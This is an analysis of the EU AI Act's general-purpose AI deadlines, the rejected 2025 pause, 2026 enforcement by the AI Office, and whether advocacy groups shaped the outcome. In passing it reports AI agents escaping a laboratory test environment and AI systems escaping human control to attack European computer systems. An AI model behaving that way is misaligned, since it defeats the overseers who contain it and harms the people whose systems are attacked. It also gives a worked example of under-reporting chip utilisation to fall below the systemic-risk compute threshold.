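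Under the pause that companies requested in July 2025, the general-purpose duties would have started on 2 August 2027. It is less clear when enforcement would have begun. The original timetable left a year between the duties and the Commission's enforcement powers, as Reuters' *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) explained. We assume that the pause would have moved both dates by two years, so enforcement would have begun in August 2028. The results for 2026 would be the same if enforcement had started with the duties in August 2027.

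| Step taken in 2026 | Under the pause | What could have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Formal requests to more than 30 companies | No legal basis | Informal questions that companies could ignore |
| Formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | No legal basis | Voluntary talks with both companies |
| OpenAI's report on the wiki incident | No duty to report under the Act | A voluntary report, perhaps under the code of practice |
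| The threat to restrict or recall a model | No legal basis under these rules | Political pressure |
| Downstream complaints about model providers | No duties to enforce | Complaints to the provider, or a claim under a contract |
| Tests of advanced models by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Probably unaffected | Access agreed with the companies |
| Investigation of X over its Grok chatbot | Unaffected | The Commission used the Digital Services Act |
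| Bans on certain AI practices, and rules on labelling deepfakes | Unaffected if the pause covered only general-purpose and high-risk rules | Separate parts of the AI Act |

ENISA's tests are the best example of what voluntary cooperation can achieve. Anthropic offered the agency access to its Mythos model before the Commission's powers began, according to Agence Europe, and by September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office might well have got similar access during a pause, at least from companies that wanted good relations with it.

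Other laws would also have helped with some harms. The Commission opened its investigation of X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But a law on online platforms is poorly suited to finding out why an agent escaped from a laboratory's test environment.

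The main loss from a pause would have been the power to compel developers to provide information and access to their models. Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that such requests would "become mandatory" once the powers took effect. While answers were still voluntary, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents that it considered inadequate, and some developers had ignored its informal questions about copyright. Large developers had also put off publishing their training summaries while there were no fines, and a pause would have given them even less reason to publish.

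To end a pause early after the July incidents, the EU would have had to pass another law. Even if it had started in late July and moved as fast as it did on the sustainability delay, it would not have regained its powers before mid-September, and the companies would still have needed time to meet duties they had expected to face a year later.

Keeping the dates gave the EU the right to demand answers within weeks of the most serious incidents so far. Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether those answers have made any model safer.

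### Why enforcement may be weaker than it looks

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said Europe had responded with silence.

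But JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported that both companies had informed EU officials about their incidents, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. Benifei could still be right if the notification came after the blog post, or if the AI Office knew and did not tell Parliament. In any case, the EU found out because OpenAI chose to disclose the hack.

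Much of the Act relies on companies to calculate their own training compute, test their own models and report their own incidents. In November, four months after the Hugging Face hack, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests it had no complete count of its own.

The AI Office is also small. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The signatories of the June 2025 letter had wanted many more staff, especially for safety. More than 30 companies are answering the August requests, so the compliance team has roughly one person per company.

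The Commission wants 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It had earlier estimated that the Digital Omnibus would require the same number of extra staff, so the new employees may spend most of their time on the AI systems that the Omnibus put under the AI Office and have little left for models.

The AI Office also has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can appoint panel members without a public call to evaluate a model, which makes an evaluation feasible with a small staff. The Commission had not announced an evaluation by early December.

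Enforcement also carries political risks. Shortly before the powers took effect, the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The fine shows that the Commission is willing to penalise a large American company, but Trump's reaction gives it a reason to be careful about doing so again.

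SaferAI and other groups had anticipated such caution. In a letter sent before enforcement began, they urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" and that the AI Office should focus on the few developers of the most capable models.

Four months is a short time to complete an investigation, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to act. The lack of an announced evaluation is stronger evidence, because the Commission cannot order a company to reduce a systemic risk without an evaluation, and the July incidents gave it an obvious reason to begin one.

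### The letter of November 2026

Three safety-oriented groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised these weaknesses in an open letter to the EU leaders in the European Council. They were joined by Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and by Stuart Russell and other researchers. They argued that systemic risk had changed fundamentally in 2026 because the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems had escaped human control and attacked European computer systems.

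According to Uuk, they wanted the EU to enforce the Act and the code of practice in full. The Commission should follow its requests for information with whatever further steps are necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. EU leaders cannot order this because the Commission is responsible for enforcement. But governments help decide the AI Office's budget, and their support would help the Commission withstand pressure from Washington.

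The signatories also asked leaders to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. They argued that all these measures would benefit European companies, whereas the companies calling for a pause in 2025 had said the rules threatened European competitiveness.

The signatories' most practical request was for the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it about training compute and safety test results, because the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. The Commission already has much of the legal power it needs to repeat a safety test, including access to a model's weights, and mainly lacks the people to do it.

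Compute is harder to check, because the estimate uses figures the company supplies. For example, if training took 1.2 × 10^25 operations with chips running at 40% of their peak speed, a developer that reported 30% would lower the estimate to 0.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office would need the data centre's own records to notice the difference.

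## How much did the defenders' campaign affect the outcome?

The general-purpose AI deadlines stayed where they were, as the defenders wanted, but this would probably have happened without their campaign. The outcome depended on three decisions: the Commission's refusal of a pause on 4 July 2025, its choice of what to postpone that November, and the law that Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026. The table rates how well six possible reasons explain each decision. The ratings are judgements, and the evidence for them follows.

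| Possible reason | July refusal | November proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to change the law | Strong | None | Some |
| A finished code of practice | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Leading developers' willingness to sign the code | Weak | Some | Some |
| The Commission's stake in its own law | Some | Some | Weak |
| Reluctance to seem to yield to Washington | Possible | Weak | Weak |
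| The defenders' pressure | Weak | Weak | Weak on dates, stronger on other provisions |

### Reasons other than the campaign

The Commission refused a pause in July and never proposed suspending the model duties later, when it had time to legislate. This suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle to a pause.

The code of practice explains more of the outcome than the campaign does. Once the code existed, governments lost interest in postponing the duties for general-purpose models but still asked to delay the high-risk rules, which had no standards, as would be expected if the code mattered. The timing fits less well, since King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025) records that the Commission received the final code on 10 July, six days after it refused a pause. But the Commission already knew on 4 July that the code was nearly ready.

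The code removed the governments' reason for pausing the model duties, but some in industry still wanted a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes industry responses to the Commission's consultation on the digital package. CCIA Europe wanted to delay the Act until at least twelve months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards became available. For general-purpose models, this would have moved the start of the duties to 24 July 2026, a year after the Commission published the training summary template. Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement altogether.

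Developers' willingness to sign can hardly explain the July refusal, because Mistral, OpenAI and the others announced their decisions afterwards. It is a better explanation for November, when most of the large American developers had signed at least part of the code and had less reason to fight the duties. Meta, which had refused to sign, was still asking for a pause.

Companies may also have given up little by signing. Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Coded for Privileged Access* that negotiators "severely watered down" most binding obligations on general-purpose AI during a 36-hour session in December 2023. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has reason to stress industry's successes. But if it is right, the deadlines survived partly because companies had already won concessions on the obligations that would take effect then.

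The Commission's decisions fit an interest in its own powers better than a wish to protect the whole Act. It gave up the high-risk dates within five months, but kept the dates for the rules it enforces itself and asked for more power for its AI Office in the same proposal. The digital-rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Commission chose to reopen the Act "instead of supporting implementation through guidance, resources and enforcement capacity".

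If the EU was reluctant to give in to Washington, it should have been firm across its digital laws, but its record is mixed. In March 2025 Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, said that concessions could not make the Trump administration happy "because it would never be enough" (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). That summer, however, some members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had not responded to Trump's tariff threats, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). In March 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine against Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (LobbyControl, 2026).

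Four days before the model duties began, the forecasting firm Stratfor (2025) predicted that American and internal pressure would probably force the EU to delay or amend the Act. It was right about the Act as a whole. The model rules could still be an exception, because they matter most to American developers and retreating on them would have looked most like giving in. But this is a guess about motives, and the Commission gave a legal explanation in July.

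### What the order of events rules out

The letter of 25 June came nine days before the refusal, so it could have influenced the decision. But its signatories asked for a stronger code and more staff, not for the Commission to keep the dates. According to Bertuzzi's interview with the Polish minister Standerski, by 11 June the Commission's internal discussions of a delay covered only the high-risk rules. If so, officials were not considering a pause for models even before the letter was published.

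The signatories' requests did not fare especially well either. A year later, the AI Office still had fewer staff than they had wanted, especially in its safety team. If the letter had influenced the Commission much, the effect would probably have shown first in how it handled those requests.

The Commission refused a pause five days before the joint letter of 9 July and six days before Caroli and Uuk's article, so neither can have caused the refusal. Even Stieffatre, in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, noted that the Commission had recently denied any pause. The letter and the article could still have influenced the Commission's November proposal to reopen the Act and delay part of it, which were the July signatories' main concerns.

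The July signatories cited the agenda of a Council working party that had met on 24 June, so at least some of them were following the negotiations closely. They may have spoken to officials well before they published anything. Businesses also pressed to keep the dates. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, issued a statement titled "Let the Clock Run", which the rights groups cited in the September letter that epicenter.works published. Officials who felt pressure to keep the dates may therefore have been responding to businesses rather than campaigners.

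### The same groups lost on the high-risk rules

The July signatories defended both the Act's general-purpose AI dates and its high-risk dates to the same Commission. If their pressure had been enough to save a date, the high-risk dates should have survived too.

The rights groups also worked harder on the high-risk rules. EDRi brought together more than 100 delegates in October to unite opposition to deregulation, and on the day of the Omnibus proposal it ran a billboard campaign across Brussels. The EU still postponed the high-risk rules. EDRi concluded that the outcome weakened the Act, emboldened industry lobbying and set "a dangerous precedent" for later changes to digital law.

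A defender could answer that safety-oriented groups concentrated on models and said little about high-risk systems, so perhaps they succeeded where the rights groups failed. The pattern fits that explanation, but models also had a finished code, duties already in force and a single regulator, and few governments wanted to delay them. The comparison can show that the coalition's pressure was not sufficient, but with only two cases and at least four other differences between them, it can't rule out that the safety-oriented groups' pressure contributed.

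The rights groups did better on smaller provisions. The industry associations DigitalEurope and Dot Europe had asked the EU to drop registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the Council kept a lighter version of the requirement. This was closer to what BEUC wanted than to what industry wanted. BEUC may have persuaded Parliament and the Council, or they may have reached that position on their own.

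### Who had the Commission's ear?

Two groups that campaign on lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, compiled most of the available figures. Corporate Europe Observatory signed the joint letter of 9 July, so it was counting its opponents' lobbyists. Both groups' raw data come from the EU's Transparency Register, in which organisations declare their own budgets.

In October 2025 the two groups estimated that the tech industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying, over 50% more than four years earlier, as Kroet reported. Companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most lobbied subject.

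Press accounts of the study give different figures that can both be right. Kroet mentions more than one meeting a day, and MLex mentions three. Over the half-year's roughly 125 working days, there were 1.2 meetings a day with the Commission, or 3.0 including meetings with members of Parliament.

Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, points out that registration is not legally mandatory and that there are no effective sanctions for bad data. LobbyControl itself found at least 16 implausibly high entries among 189 declared budgets of €1 million or more, and suspects other companies of declaring too little. The totals are therefore useful for showing a trend but too unreliable for exact comparisons. LobbyControl's later figure of €73 million for tech covers only the 23 largest spenders, so it does not mean that spending halved.

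Civil society had much less access to the Commission than business did. Table.Media counted meetings with commissioners' personal staff in 2025, on all subjects, and found that 69% were with companies and business associations and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The share for non-governmental organisations had been 22% under the previous Commission. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil-society organisations among 138 attendees at five workshops that the Commission held while preparing the Omnibus.

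None of these counts separates out meetings about the pause. A company that met the Commission in May 2025 may have discussed the code, the dates or the cost of data centres. The figures are also hard to square with a simple theory that access decides outcomes, because the model duties fall most directly on some of the biggest spenders, yet the dates for those duties were kept. Perhaps these companies cared more about the content of the code and used their meetings to change it.

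The two groups also compared the text of the Omnibus proposals with industry's demands. Seven of the eight changes they examined, across several digital laws, closely matched industry positions, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). But they examined only changes the Commission had proposed, which leaves out the demands it ignored. Starting from industry's demands gives a lower share of matches. DigitalEurope wanted to delay the high-risk rules until twelve months after the standards, and the proposal included something similar. It did not include CCIA Europe's wider delay or Meta's general pause. Several governments had also asked for the high-risk delay, so matching wording cannot show whose request the Commission was answering.

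### What the groups claim for themselves

Advocacy groups have a reason to exaggerate their successes, because donors read their annual reports, so it is informative when they don't claim one. When EDRi presented its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network credited itself with "a key role" in ending a deadlock among governments over the scanning of private messages, and said the Commission had used its recommendations in guidelines on prohibited AI. On the AI Act's timetable, it mentioned only that deregulation "threatened delays and dilution". However, EDRi published this two weeks after Parliament had approved the high-risk delay, which was a poor time to present the remaining deadlines as a success.

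The safety-oriented groups claimed other successes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the group's achievements by quarter, including a blueprint for a European AI research centre modelled on CERN, but the list does not mention the pause.

LawAI, a legal research institute, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its director, Christoph Winter, advised the AI Office on the law while experts drafted the code's safety chapter. If the model dates survived mainly because the code was finished, people who helped finish it probably did more for those dates, though less directly, than people who signed letters. However, this is LawAI's own account of Winter's role, and he was one of many people who worked on the code.

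Lawmakers had better access than most campaigners. Benifei and other former negotiators met AI Office staff on 25 March 2025, the day they sent their letter about the code, and he told Meyer that "the issues we raised have been considered". Marietje Schaake, one of the experts drafting the code, praised part of the letter two days later. Even so, by July Benifei was among the members complaining about last-minute cuts to the code. There is no published record of a similar exchange between critics and drafters about the deadlines.

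### Could the campaign have kept a pause off the agenda?

The defenders can reasonably reply that advocacy may matter more by discouraging officials from writing proposals than by defeating them. In autumn 2025, a Commission official considering whether to pause the rules for general-purpose models could foresee objections from Nobel laureates, consumer groups and the members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act. If officials dropped the idea for that reason, the campaign worked without leaving a public record.

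The public record would look the same whether the defenders prevented a pause or officials never wanted one. Distinguishing the two would require internal documents, such as a Commission paper listing the options for the Omnibus, early drafts of the proposal, or comments from the departments consulted on it. If officials listed a pause for general-purpose models but rejected it because Parliament or civil society would object, that would be good evidence that the defenders affected the outcome. If officials rejected it because the code of practice was ready, or never listed it, the defenders' campaign would look much less important. Records of the groups' meetings with officials before 4 July and interviews with those officials would also help. Anyone can request such documents under the EU's rules on public access, though the Commission can refuse to release some of them.

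Public evidence gives the theory limited support. The Commission proposed the high-risk delay even though the July signatories had told it in writing that they would object. It also used the same method again despite criticism of the first omnibus package. The theory therefore requires that officials feared a fight over models more than one over hiring and credit scoring. They may have, because a pause for models would have suspended duties already in force and most visibly benefited large American companies. But a cautious official could have noticed both of these facts about the rules without any campaign.
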